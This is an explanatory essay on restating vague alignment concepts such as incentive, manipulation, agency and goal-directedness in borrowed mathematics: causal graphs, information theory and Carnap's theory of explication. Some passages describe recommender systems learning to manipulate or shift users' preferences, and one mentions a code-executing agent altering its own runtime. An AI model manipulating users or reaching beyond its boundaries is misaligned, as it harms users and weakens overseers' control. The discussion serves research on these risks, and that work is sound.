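# Restating AI alignment concepts in borrowed mathematics

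## Vague notions in alignment and the mathematics used to restate them

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what their designers and users intend. Much of its reasoning uses ordinary words such as "incentive", "agent", "deception" and "abstraction". These words work well enough among people, but when alignment researchers apply them to news feeds, game-playing programs and language models, it is often unclear what would make a sentence containing them true. Some researchers have responded by restating such words in mathematics from another field, such as the theory of causal graphs or information theory.

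The sentence "the recommender has an incentive to manipulate its users" has at least two readings, and for some systems one is true and the other false. A recommender is the program that picks the posts or videos a person sees. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar claim, that recommenders trained over long horizons "will have direct incentives to manipulate users".

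### Two readings of "incentive"

Suppose a company trains a recommender to predict which posts its users will click. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that such a system can improve its score either by predicting better or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. Suppose also that the training is myopic, meaning that each adjustment depends only on the score for the current recommendation and not on what happens to the user afterwards. Does the system have an incentive to change its users?

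On one reading it does. Changing the users would raise the score, and that is all the word means. On the other reading it does not, because nothing in the training would push the system toward that behaviour, however long the training ran. Krueger and colleagues keep both readings and give them different names. An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would learn the behaviour at better than chance rates, and otherwise it is hidden. (They reserve a further word, "pursued", for an incentive on which the learner really acts.)

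Krueger and colleagues show the difference in a very small experiment. A learner has to guess two numbers at every step. Both come from bell curves centred on zero, so guessing zero for each minimises the expected error at that step. But a guess above 0.5 for the second number removes all the variance from the first number at the next step. Guessing slightly over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number and saves an error equal to the variance of the first, so the learner has an incentive to guess high whenever that variance exceeds 0.25. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent, which nudges the guesses to reduce the current error, did not learn to guess high. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically overwrites the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Learners that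 happened to guess high could now outscore the others and be copied, so failure rates could become high even though nobody had changed how guesses were scored.

The same thing happened in a simulated news feed, where recommenders trained with the added procedure produced earlier, faster and larger drift in users' interests. Krueger and colleagues built the possibility of drift into the simulation, so the result is not evidence of how far real users drift. But it shows that changing the training method can turn the sentence about the recommender from false to true on one reading, while it stays true on the other. An engineer who uses the word "incentive" for both readings may conclude that a myopic recommender is safe and then change the optimiser without realising that this could increase the drift.

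"Manipulate" also lacks an agreed definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four ingredients in existing definitions: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Definitions differ in which of these they require, so two people can agree on every fact about a recommender system and still disagree about whether it manipulates anyone.

### Deconfusion

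Nate Soares, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, named the work of clearing up such muddles "deconfusion". In MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, he described it as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. A ten-year-old, or a first-rate mathematician in 1700, gets stuck on how 8 plus infinity can still be infinity, and on what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides. A twenty-year-old today can avoid this confusion without being any cleverer than the mathematicians of 1700, by learning the concepts that Georg Cantor and later mathematicians worked out.

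Soares also gave an example from alignment. Deep Blue and AlphaGo, programs that play chess and Go, seem unlikely to take over the world partly because they do not reason about the real world. Soares tried to define this kind of reasoning. It cannot require that the true universe literally be among the possibilities a system considers, since ancient humans reasoned well about their surroundings without knowing that physical equations describe them. Perhaps it requires internal models that somehow represent the whole of reality, but this does not explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts and a chessboard does not. Soares could not finish the definition, and he took this as a sign that he was still confused.

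Soares's historical examples are encouraging. For instance, James Clerk Maxwell put into three lines what Michael Faraday had needed hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams to convey. But the examples are all successes picked with hindsight, and plenty of formal systems have led nowhere. Soares conceded that the case for MIRI's own results rested mostly on abstract argument, with only weak support from concrete demonstrations. "Deconfusion" therefore names an aim, and how to tell whether a formal definition has achieved it is a separate question. Demski's short encyclopedia entry *Deconfusion* separates a narrow sense of the word (the branch of research that MIRI described) from a broad one that applies to any subject. Only the broad sense covers all the work with borrowed mathematics, since much of it comes from people outside MIRI.

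Soares said little about method. The alignment researcher Adam Shimi tried to supply one in *Looking Deeper at Deconfusion* (adamShimi, 2021). For Shimi, deconfusion reduces a confused idea to ideas that people already understand better, always with an application in mind, although he counts curiosity as an application. He lists symptoms of confusion, and several fit the recommender: people slide between two meanings of a word without noticing, they disagree and can never find the source of the disagreement, or their intuitions cover only a small fraction of the cases the word is supposed to apply to.

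The work can yield a handle, a language or a translation. A handle is a definition, or anything else that fixes the concept firmly enough for people to criticise it. The best handle is a fully precise formal definition, but a list of examples or even a story can serve. Shimi counts as handles both Alex Turner's mathematical definition of power-seeking and Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*, which tells a story about how alignment might go wrong. A language is a system of concepts in which people can build handles. Shimi's rule of thumb is that one can apply a handle directly but must first use a language to clarify something else. A translation links the confused topic to a better understood field, so that nobody has to build a new language. It can be as loose as an analogy or as strict as an exact correspondence between two mathematical structures.

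Shimi wrote in June 2021 that he knew of no translation from alignment, and he took his examples from computer science, including Claude Shannon's master's thesis, which connected electrical circuits with Boolean logic, and the Curry–Howard correspondence, which matches proofs with programs. His remark was already doubtful then. Shimi lists Cartesian frames, a formalism for describing what an agent can do, among MIRI's languages. Scott Garrabrant, the MIRI mathematician who developed them, had stated in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* in October 2020 that they are exactly the same objects as Chu spaces, which mathematicians had studied for decades. This is a strict correspondence with a better understood field, but it may not clarify anything about agents, and Shimi himself values a translation only for the handles it provides.

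Shimi wrote that anyone with some practice can produce a formal definition, and that the hard part is to argue that it captures the concept and that no rival formula would fit the same argument. A later essay, *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, describes the trap of a researcher who, after an informal attempt fails, writes equations from the start.

### Three ways of borrowing

Mathematics has come into alignment research by different routes, and the route affects what comes along with it.

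Researchers adopted the existing theory of causal graphs in full. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) combines Judea Pearl's models of cause and effect with influence diagrams, which Ronald Howard and others developed to help people make better decisions. The paper instead uses the diagram to describe a machine learning system and its objective, and the theorems to predict which facts an optimal system would respond to and which it could gain by influencing. This work is the source of the usual formal definition of an incentive and of the causal influence diagram, a causal graph whose nodes are marked as decisions, utilities or ordinary variables. Some of the theorems were decades old. The approach also keeps the older theory's requirements, above all that someone must choose the variables and arrows beforehand. Carroll and colleagues warn that it is often unclear what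 the nodes should be for a given training setup.

Cartesian frames seem to match Chu spaces by coincidence. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) introduces them as a generalised decision matrix, a table with one row for each thing the agent might do, one column for each way the environment might be, and the resulting world in each cell. Chu spaces come from the category theorist Michael Barr and his student Po-Hsiang Chu, who were not studying agency. The slides for an October 2020 talk, also titled *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), list three conceptual sources, which are Marcus Hutter's model of an agent exchanging signals with an environment, Pearl's work on causality, and game theory. Chu spaces are not on the list, which suggests that the idea about agents came first, though it does not settle the matter. The match soon proved useful either way. *Additive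 Operations on Cartesian Frames* consists mostly of standard facts about Chu spaces, in notation from linear logic, with proposals about what each fact means for an agent. For instance, the standard "sum" of two Chu spaces represents an agent who can first choose which of two situations to be in, as when a woman sitting at a chessboard may either play or clear it away and have lunch.

Garrabrant modeled finite factored sets on Pearl's theory of causality, as he explained to Filan (2021) in the podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*. He admires Pearl's method for inferring what comes before what from statistical data, and he kept its aim but dropped its graphs because of a problem with abstraction. An agent's picture of the future is a coarse copy of the future itself, but the part of Pearl's theory that Garrabrant values most does not allow variables that are exact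 functions of one another. He argues that if X and X′ always carry the same information, it makes no sense to ask which of them a third variable depends on, yet drawing a causal graph requires choosing one.

The three bodies of mathematics therefore need different kinds of scrutiny. Much of the theory of causal graphs was already well established, but a diagram may not fit the real system it is meant to describe. The algebra of Cartesian frames is equally secure, but it is less clear that each operation can be read as a statement about agents. Finite factored sets needed their own theorems, because their resemblance to Pearl's theory does not guarantee that its results carry over.

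### Variables, independence and bits

A random variable is a quantity that takes different values in different possible situations, with a probability for each value. Let F be 1 if a user's feed is political and 0 if it is not, and let O be 1 if the user holds strong political opinions and 0 if the opinions are mild. Suppose each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that feed and opinions match three times out of four:

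| | O = 1 (strong) | O = 0 (mild) |
|---|---|---|
| F = 1 (political) | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| F = 0 (not political) | 1/8 | 3/8 |

Two variables are independent if the probability of every pair of values is the product of their separate probabilities. If F and O were independent, every cell would be 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Not every cell is 1/4, so F and O are dependent.

Two things are conditionally independent if they are independent once the value of a third is known. Suppose two users get the same feed, which is political half the time. Each user holds strong opinions with probability 3/4 if the feed is political and 1/4 if it isn't, and neither user's opinions affect the other's. Both hold strong opinions with probability 1/2 × (3/4)² + 1/2 × (1/4)² = 5/16. This is more than the 1/4 we would get if their opinions were independent, so one user's opinions are a clue to the other's. But once we know that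 the feed is political, the probability that both hold strong opinions is 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, so the first user's opinions tell us nothing more about the second's. The same is true if we know the feed isn't political, so the two users' opinions are independent given the feed.

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X whose values have probabilities p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a variable whose value is certain has an entropy of 0. Before anyone looks at the feed, O is as uncertain as a fair coin, so H(O) = 1. After one learns F, the probabilities for O are 3/4 and 1/4 in one order or the other, and the formula gives about 0.81 bits. Mutual information is the difference, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

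I(F; O) = H(O) − H(O | F) ≈ 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits.

Mutual information is zero exactly when two variables are independent. For the two users who share a feed, it is about 0.05 bits, and it falls to zero given the feed. Conditional mutual information therefore measures, in bits, how far two variables are from conditional independence.

Mutual information is symmetric, so the feed and the opinions each carry 0.19 bits about the other. Mutual information alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the feed changes people's opinions.

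### Causes and interventions

A directed acyclic graph is a set of nodes joined by arrows, in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. In a causal graph, the nodes are variables, and an arrow from one to another means that the first is a direct cause of the second. If F is a company's feed and O is people's opinions, an arrow between them can be F → O, where the feed shapes opinions, or O → F, where the company fits the feed to opinions people already hold.

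A structural causal model, in the version that Everitt and colleagues take from Pearl, has four parts: noise variables that stand for everything the model leaves out, the ordinary variables, a function for each ordinary variable that computes its value from its direct causes and its own noise, and a probability distribution under which the noise variables are independent. In a model where the feed shapes opinions, a fair coin toss sets F, and O equals F unless the noise flips it, which happens with probability 1/4. In a model where the feed follows opinions, the coin toss sets O, and F is copied from O with the same chance of a flip. Both models yield exactly the table above, so no amount of data from watching users can distinguish them.

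Intervening on F, the variable for whether the feed is political, distinguishes a model in which the feed shapes opinions from one in which it follows them. The intervention, written do(F = 1), replaces the function that computes F with the constant 1 and leaves every other function alone. If the feed shapes opinions, do(F = 1) raises the probability of strong opinions from 1/2 to 3/4. If the feed follows opinions, the probability stays at 1/2, because the intervention has cut the only link between them. Observing a political feed gives 3/4 in both models. The worry about manipulation is about what the recommender's choices do to people, so it concerns the intervention, and a correlation between feeds and opinions cannot settle it.

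### Chains, forks and colliders

D-separation is a rule for reading off from a graph with more than two variables which of them are independent given which others. It considers one path at a time, ignoring the direction of the arrows while tracing the path, and checks whether any middle node blocks it.

In a chain, F → O → C, the feed shapes opinions, and opinions alone determine how much a user clicks. Feed and clicks are dependent, but they are independent given the opinions, because the feed affects clicks only through opinions. In a fork, O₁ ← F → O₂, one feed shapes two users' opinions. As shown above, those opinions are dependent, but independent given the feed.

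In a collider, F → W ← S, by contrast, conditioning on the middle variable can make two independent causes dependent. Suppose a user complains (W) exactly when the feed is political (F) or the page is slow (S), where F and S are independent and each happens half the time. Among users who complained, the feed is political with probability 2/3. That probability rises to 1 if the page was fast, because nothing else could have prompted the complaint, and falls to 1/2 if the page was slow. Conditioning on something further downstream, such as an email about the complaint, can also make F and S dependent.

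A set Z of known variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle node is in Z, or a collider whose middle node is not in Z and has no descendants in Z. If Z blocks every path between X and Y, then Z d-separates them, and they are independent given Z whatever functions and probabilities the model uses. If a path is open, X and Y may be dependent given Z, but they need not be, because influences along different paths can cancel. This is why Everitt and colleagues say a graph "admits" an incentive if at least one model with that graph has it, even though a particular model may not.

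Chains and forks leave the same pattern in data, while a collider leaves a different one. This difference sometimes lets Pearl's methods recover the direction of an arrow without an experiment, and Garrabrant wanted to keep that ability.

### Agents inside the world

All these tools assume that somebody outside the graph has drawn it and marked one node as the agent's decision. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about and acts on, so it has no such outside. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside one. Alexei sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy has no fixed input and output channels, is smaller than the world she must model, can reason about and alter herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything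 around her. The usual theory of choice tells an agent to take the action with the best expected result, which presupposes a function from actions to results. Alexei has such a function, but Emmy's action is just another fact about her world. If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will not take a ten-dollar bill, the expected value of taking it, computed by conditional probability, is 0/0. Intervention avoids the division by zero, because do(A = 10), which sets her action to taking the bill, makes sense even when A = 10 has probability zero. But it works only once someone has decided which part of the world is the decision. Demski and Garrabrant observe that if an exact copy of Emmy is running somewhere else, whether an intervention on her choice should also change the copy's choice depends on where one draws the boundary around the agent.

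The standard model of an Alexei is AIXI, Hutter's idealized learning agent, which weighs every computable environment but is itself uncomputable, so it cannot occur in any environment it considers. People had long asserted that AIXI fails as a model of an embedded agent. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to prove such claims as theorems, working mainly with a variant that treats its own actions as part of the history to be predicted. Current engineering is in some ways closer to Alexei than to Emmy. According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), agents based on language models connect a learned core to an engineered runtime through a symbolic interface, which makes them easier to assemble and govern but creates bottlenecks and sensitivity at the interface. The boundary between such an agent and the world depends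 partly on how people built it. It is less firm than Alexei's, since an agent with permission to execute code may be able to change the runtime that is supposed to lie outside it.

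## How to tell a clarified notion from a renamed one

A mathematical definition clarifies a vague word when it lets people draw a distinction, prove a result or reach a decision that they couldn't before. Some definitions only let people say the same things in new vocabulary. Krueger and colleagues' two readings of "incentive" do more than that, because an engineer who confuses them can make a recommender worse without noticing. Most cases are harder to judge. Philosophers argued about how to judge them in the mid-twentieth century, and alignment researchers have since added a test.

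### Carnap's four requirements

Rudolf Carnap used "explication" to mean replacing a vague concept with a more exact one, and in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he set four requirements for the replacement. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015) discuss them in detail in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*.

- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one, although Carnap allows considerable differences.
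- Exactness: explicit rules govern its use and tie it to a system of other scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: it helps people formulate many general statements, which are empirical laws in science and theorems in logic.
- Simplicity, which matters least.

One of Carnap's examples is temperature, which physicists use in place of the everyday concept "warmer". *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder, 2018) explains how temperature meets Carnap's requirements. When one thing feels warmer than another, it usually has the higher temperature. Thermometers supply precise rules, temperature appears in laws such as the ideal gas law, and both the rules and the laws are simple. Carnap also discusses how zoologists replaced the everyday concept "fish" with a technical one, Piscis. The two do not even roughly coincide, but Carnap thought the zoologists were right because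 he valued fruitfulness more than similarity, and Piscis let them state more laws than a concept closer to "fish" would have.

Exactness comes in degrees, and one explication can start where another stopped. Dutilh Novaes and Reck trace the idea of a deductive argument from the debates in Plato's Academy to Aristotle's definition of a syllogism, then to the formal system of his *Prior Analytics*. Each step made the idea more exact and narrower. The definition dropped arguments from analogy and example, which debaters used all the time. The formal system kept only arguments with two premises, built from sentences of forms such as "All A is B". So a definition can make an idea more exact and still lose much of what the word covered.

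Carnap also recommended explaining the old concept informally before constructing its replacement, with examples of which uses are intended and which are not. Dutilh Novaes and Reck think he put too little emphasis on this step. By their account, when John Etchemendy argued in 1990 that Alfred Tarski's formal definition of logical consequence fails to capture the intuitive notion, he did not say what that notion was, and this held back the debate that followed. Someone who objects that a formal definition of "agent" misses what people mean by agency can easily make the same mistake.

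### Strawson's objection

P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication does not solve philosophical problems. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. Philosophers often take his objection to be that explication changes the subject, but Pinder argues there is more to it and reconstructs it with an example about warmth.

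Suppose a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. A plate cannot be both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to say that only one of them is mistaken. So it seems that the plate is neither warm nor cold, nor anything else of the kind, which is hard to believe. If we replace "warm" with "has a high temperature", the puzzle disappears, because a thermometer will show that Jessica or Luke is wrong. But anyone who was puzzled about warmth still does not know which step in the original argument was mistaken, or why it looked right, and Strawson thought that a solution had to supply both.

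Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes but too crude for some. Nobody accuses a bacteriologist who cuts specimens with a microtome, a machine for making very thin slices, of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Pinder agrees with Patrick Maher's answer that the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife, whereas Strawson's philosopher is asking about the everyday concept itself.

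In alignment, how much Strawson's objection matters depends on what the original question was about. If a company wants to know whether its recommender will shift users' interests, the question is about the recommender, and the company can drop the word "incentive" once it has a better concept. Astronomers similarly replaced their old concept of a planet after the discovery of Eris, an icy object more massive than Pluto, left them unsure whether they had found a tenth planet. Their new definition excludes both objects. They wanted a principled way to classify objects and did not need to explain anyone's puzzlement about the old word. But a user who asks whether a chatbot deceived them is asking about deception as people ordinarily understand it, and a definition designed for proving theorems may not answer that question.

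Maher also suggested how an exact concept can help with questions about the vague one. His example is the claim that finding an F that is also G confirms the law "All F are G". Trying to formalise this claim shows that it is incomplete, because what confirms a law depends on what one already knows. If we assume no relevant knowledge, we can prove that the claim is false under Maher's preferred definition of confirmation. Maher translates the proof back into ordinary terms, checks that it still seems sound, and concludes that the original claim is false. Pinder notes that this works only while both concepts stay in use, so it does not answer Strawson's complaint about replacement.

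Strawson accepted that exact concepts can help when they stay close to everyday ones, but he thought the clarification comes mainly from the informal remarks that explain where the new concept follows the old one and where it departs from it. This seems right about much alignment work. A paper that defines "deception" in symbols and goes straight on to theorems omits the explanation readers need to judge whether the theorems are about deception.

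### The paradox of adequate formalization

Similarity and fruitfulness are in tension. A formal definition has to match the old concept closely enough to be a definition of that concept, but to be worth constructing it also has to reveal something the old concept did not. Dutilh Novaes and Reck call this tension the "paradox of adequate formalization". It descends from a puzzle that C. H. Langford raised in 1942 about G. E. Moore's philosophy. The puzzle is that a correct analysis of a concept is identical to the concept, and so tells us nothing new.

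Carnap responded to the problem by denying that the old concept and its new definition have to be identical. Dutilh Novaes and Reck agree, but they think some of the problem remains, because a definition with no similarity to the old concept doesn't define anything people had asked about. When a referee suggested that this is just a trade-off between two goods, they insisted that it is something stronger.

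A definition can agree with the old concept wherever people were confident and still be informative about cases where they were not, so "paradox" may be too strong a word. Temperature mostly agrees with people's judgments of what is warmer, and it also appears in a gas law that nobody could have stated in terms of how things feel. But neither agreement with intuition nor informativeness is enough by itself. A perfect match with intuition is a warning sign, since the definition may be a relabeling, and an impressive body of theorems doesn't prove that the definition is still about the original subject.

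Dutilh Novaes and Reck also offer evidence that formulas can improve on intuition. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared trained professionals with simple statistical rules. In a typical study, counsellors predicted the grades of college freshmen after interviewing each student for 45 minutes and reading several test results and a personal statement. A formula that used only high school grades and one aptitude test beat 11 of the 14 counsellors. In later research, such rules did better than human judgment in about 60% of cases and equally well in the rest. Dutilh Novaes and Reck attribute this to the fact that people apply a formula mechanically, which keeps out irrelevant impressions.

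This evidence does not carry over very well to definitions of words like "agent". Anyone could check the formula against the grades the students eventually got, but there is no list of known agents for checking a definition of agency. The formula was also used to answer the same question as the counsellors, whereas when somebody formalises a vague word, it is unclear whether the new definition still addresses the original question.

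### Ad hoc definitions

In *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that a formula deserves trust only if the intuitive requirements behind it rule out every other formula. This test can be applied without already knowing the right answer.

He makes the argument with an invented story set in the early twentieth century. People want to measure how much information one variable contains about another, and the statistician Karl Pearson offers them the square of his correlation coefficient:

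ρ² = (E[XY] − E[X]E[Y])² / (Var(X) Var(Y)),

where E stands for the average and Var for the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. This has some sensible properties. If X and Y carry no information about each other, then ρ² is 0. If ρ² is 1, then each tells us everything about the other. It is also symmetric and easy to calculate. Engineers at Bell Telephone then need to make sure that an enemy who sees some data Y learns nothing about a secret message X. They design their system so that the correlation is zero, and the enemy reads the messages anyway.

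Data can be uncorrelated with a message and still reveal information about it. Let the message X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the visible data be Y = X². The averages of X and XY = X³ are both 0, so the correlation between X and Y is 0. But an enemy who sees Y = 0 knows that X is 0, and one who sees Y = 1 has narrowed three possibilities to two.

Mutual information registers the leak. Y is 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3, so its entropy is

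H(Y) = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits.

Anyone who knows X also knows Y, so H(Y | X) = 0, and the mutual information is about 0.918 bits. We can check this by counting the bits needed to send X. Sending it to someone who knows nothing takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits on average. If the receiver already knows Y, it takes one bit two thirds of the time and nothing otherwise, or about 0.667 bits on average. The difference is again 0.918 bits, so the enemy has learned more than half of the information in the message from data that is uncorrelated with it.

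The engineers knew that no information implies zero correlation, but they wrongly relied on the converse, which nobody had argued for. Wentworth finds a more general mistake in choosing ρ² because of properties that other formulas share. The squared correlation of e^X and e^Y, for example, is also 0 when there is no information, guarantees full information when it is 1, and is symmetric. For the message above it is about 0.07, while ρ² is 0. Since the stated reasons do not favour either formula, they give no grounds for expecting either one to behave as information should in a new situation. An ad hoc definition is a formula that fits some intuitions about a notion when other formulas fit them equally well.

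Shannon's argument for mutual information leaves nothing to choose once we say that we want the average number of bits that knowing Y saves in sending X. Wentworth credits Shimi with comparing the intuitive requirements to a set of equations and the definition to a solution. If the equations have many solutions, it is misleading to pick one and present it as the answer. If they have only one, any further property that people expect of the concept either holds for that solution or was wrongly expected, so the definition can correct the intuitions that led to it.

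Wentworth connects this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people optimise for it. A formula that usually matches a concept may work well until somebody, such as an enemy codebreaker, searches for cases where the two differ. This matters a great deal in alignment, where the training process of a powerful AI system may do the searching.

According to Wentworth, the requirements have to pin down as much as the intuition does, which is sometimes a whole family of formulas rather than exactly one. Suppose somebody's requirements describe a sphere. If they had a particular circle in mind, picking one circle on the sphere is arbitrary, but if they had the sphere itself in mind, the requirements are already complete.

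A formula can also look ad hoc until someone states the use that singles it out. For example, variance measures spread by the average squared distance from the mean, and it may be unclear why this is better than the average distance. A stronger reason than ease of calculation is that variances of independent variables add up, and when one sums many independent copies of a variable, the shape of the result depends only on the mean and the variance. This makes variance the measure of spread to use for studying such sums, though it may not be for other purposes.

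Mutual information has limits of the same kind. Suppose we apply a cryptographic hash function separately to a large random number X and to X + 1, then delete X. The two outputs can have high mutual information, but nobody with a realistic amount of computing power could use one to learn about the other. Or suppose somebody has to guess a number from 1 to 10 and loses more the further off they are. Learning whether the number is odd and learning whether it is above 5 each give them one bit, but the second bit is far more useful. Shannon's requirement singles out a formula for the average number of bits needed to send a message, but that doesn't mean the formula captures everything people mean by "information".

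### Traps of formalization

Wentworth wrote his post after criticising a definition of Shimi's. Shimi had tried to measure goal-directedness, which is roughly how far a system's behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of a goal. One part of the measure was based on how far the system's actions fall short, on average, of the actions that a given goal favours. Wentworth asked why it had to be that formula rather than one of many similar ones. He also found that adding the same constant to the value of every action changes the measure, even though the goal stays the same because the ranking of the actions and the gaps between their values do not change.

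Suppose a simplified measure of goal-directedness takes the shortfall between the system's action and the best action, as a share of the best action's score. A smaller shortfall means the system is more goal-directed. If the best action scores 10 on the goal and the system takes one that scores 8, the shortfall is 20%. Adding 90 to every score changes these to 100 and 98, and the shortfall drops to 2%. The system now looks much more goal-directed, even though its behavior and its goal are the same.

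Shimi came to agree after a private conversation with Wentworth. In his essay on the traps of formalization, he admits that his own definition was an instance of the first trap, which he calls obsessive formalization. A researcher in this trap hurries to write down some formula, is relieved to be doing mathematics again, and studies the formula's properties without checking whether it fits the concept. Shimi also admits that he wrote a post arguing that he could make sense of goal-directedness without looking at applications, which he later decided was wrong.

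The other mistake is to judge a definition as a piece of mathematics. Shimi observes that useful definitions in alignment mostly need only simple objects such as graphs and probability distributions, and warns against preferring elegance to accuracy. Researchers also should not aim for the greatest possible generality. If every case they will meet involves Euclidean space, there is little point in working out which axioms of topology the definition needs. Shimi directs this advice at people trained in mathematics or computer science. He gives philosophers and most social scientists the opposite advice, to build more models.

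Shimi suggests imagining that a definition has failed and looking for where it did. He did this with a later version of his own definition, looking for cases in which it barely distinguished a goal from its opposite. He also suggests building several toy models that contradict each other, which makes it obvious that one cannot just pick a favourite. Scott Garrabrant told Shimi that he deliberately keeps ideas vague for a long time, until they settle into a final formal shape.

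Shimi also passes on Wentworth's advice to begin with one application and define the concept for that purpose alone. Wentworth added that one must then do the same for other applications and unify the results. He does not expect a good definition from fewer than three uses, and he compares the process to finding a point on a map by taking bearings from several places. The uses should be as different as possible while still seeming to involve the same phenomenon. This is sensible, although three is only a rule of thumb.

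*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure for causal models and for Markov decision processes, the standard models of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. It adapts a framework for inferring goals from behaviour and proves that the measure has several desirable properties. This is progress, but it isn't enough to pass Wentworth's test, because other measures could have the same properties. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) considers attempts to detect goals from behaviour and from a system's internal states, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If that is right, a researcher might state every requirement for a measure and still have to specify who is attributing the goals.

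### Does understanding a notion mean being able to formalise it?

Alignment researchers disagree about how much weight to put on formalization. One of Shimi's readers argued that once someone has really clarified a notion, formalizing it should take little further effort, so people who think they understand a notion but cannot formalize it should suspect that they are still confused. On this view, the formal version need not have any other use. Writing it is like writing a small program to check whether one understands an algorithm.

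Shimi replied that how much precision is necessary depends on the purpose. A programmer needs a formal definition to build a concept into software, but people already reason usefully about deception or myopic training without one. He also thought most of the formal work his reader admired was incomplete. Of the work on power-seeking, Cartesian frames and abstraction, he believed only the work on abstraction had a reputation for fully clarifying its concept.

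In the end, Shimi and his reader disagreed about very little. Shimi accepted that a completely clarified concept should allow a formal model, and his reader accepted that people can make progress without one. Failure to formalise a notion is therefore some evidence of confusion, but success is much weaker evidence of understanding, since Shimi had himself produced a formula for a notion he did not yet understand.

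*Math That Clicks*, an essay on choosing mathematical definitions, suggests checking whether a reader can start from the mathematics and recover the concept. One could test this by showing colleagues a formula without its name and asking what they think it measures. If a definition makes sense only with its name attached, much of its meaning probably comes from the name.

We can judge formulas by intuition, but intuition can also be an obstacle. In *Formalization as Suspension of Intuition*, Shimi draws on an idea from the French philosopher of science Gaston Bachelard. Euclid's geometry fits everyday experience so well that people took it for a fact about the world and struggled to conceive of other geometries. Bachelard thought that mathematicians escaped this by treating "point" and "line" as bare symbols that obey axioms, so they could explore what follows from changing the axioms. A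 commenter objected that Euclid had already stated his geometry in axioms and that people had always had spheres to look at, yet discovering other geometries still took about two thousand years. Shimi answered that Euclid's axioms had made the familiar intuitions more concrete and so harder to question, and that it was the later, more abstract treatment that helped.

The history is open to dispute, but the possibility matters for Wentworth's test because if the intuitive requirements are mistaken, a formula that they single out will be too. A researcher may do better to drop one of the requirements and see what follows.

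### Shannon's warning

Eight years after Shannon founded information theory, researchers were applying it in biology, psychology, linguistics, economics and several other fields. Shannon (1956) warned in *The Bandwagon* that the field's prosperity could collapse overnight once people realised that "a few exciting words" such as "information" and "entropy" do not solve every problem.

He expected many of the theory's concepts to prove useful in other fields. But he pointed out that its core is a branch of mathematics, a deductive system that does not depend on any facts about psychology or economics. Applying it to people requires framing hypotheses and testing them, and he stressed that this is slow work, unlike translating words into a new domain. For instance, a person may in some situations act like an ideal decoder, the best possible device for recovering a message from a noisy signal,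 but only experiments can show whether this is so, not theorems about ideal decoders.

The same division applies in alignment, where no theorem about causal graphs can determine whether a particular recommender system fits a given graph. Shannon's warning therefore applies most strongly to work that borrows a well-established theory, because readers may assume that the new application is as certain as the theorems.

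### Five questions to ask of a definition

These arguments suggest five questions to put to any formal definition of a vague word.

1. Do the stated requirements single out this definition, or would a rival meet them too?
2. Does it separate things that the word ran together?
3. Does it yield a result that could have come out otherwise?
4. Could it change a decision, or show that someone using it has made an error?
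5. Which modelling choices now carry the vagueness that used to lie in the word?

A definition does not need a good answer to all five questions. Distinguishing two readings of a word can be valuable before anyone has proved anything about the distinction. But a definition is only a relabeling, however sophisticated its mathematics, if many other definitions meet the same requirements, it doesn't separate meanings that the original word combined, and no result or decision depends on it.

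For a theorem, the question about results is whether somebody who understood the definition might reasonably have expected the opposite, since a theorem could not literally have come out otherwise. Many statements follow so directly from the author's definition that proving them tests nothing. Experiments are more straightforward. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training to their number-guessing task, the learners might have gone on guessing zero, so the result is informative.

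Theorems also take much less human effort to produce than they used to. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, and used about three hours' worth of computing per solution. The solved problems included 90 of the top 500 open problems on one ranking. Carnap measured a concept's fruitfulness partly by the number of theorems it makes possible. When theorems took human experts months or years, a large body of them was some evidence that good judges had found the concept worth their time. Theorems from a model that will work on any definition it receives don't provide that evidence.

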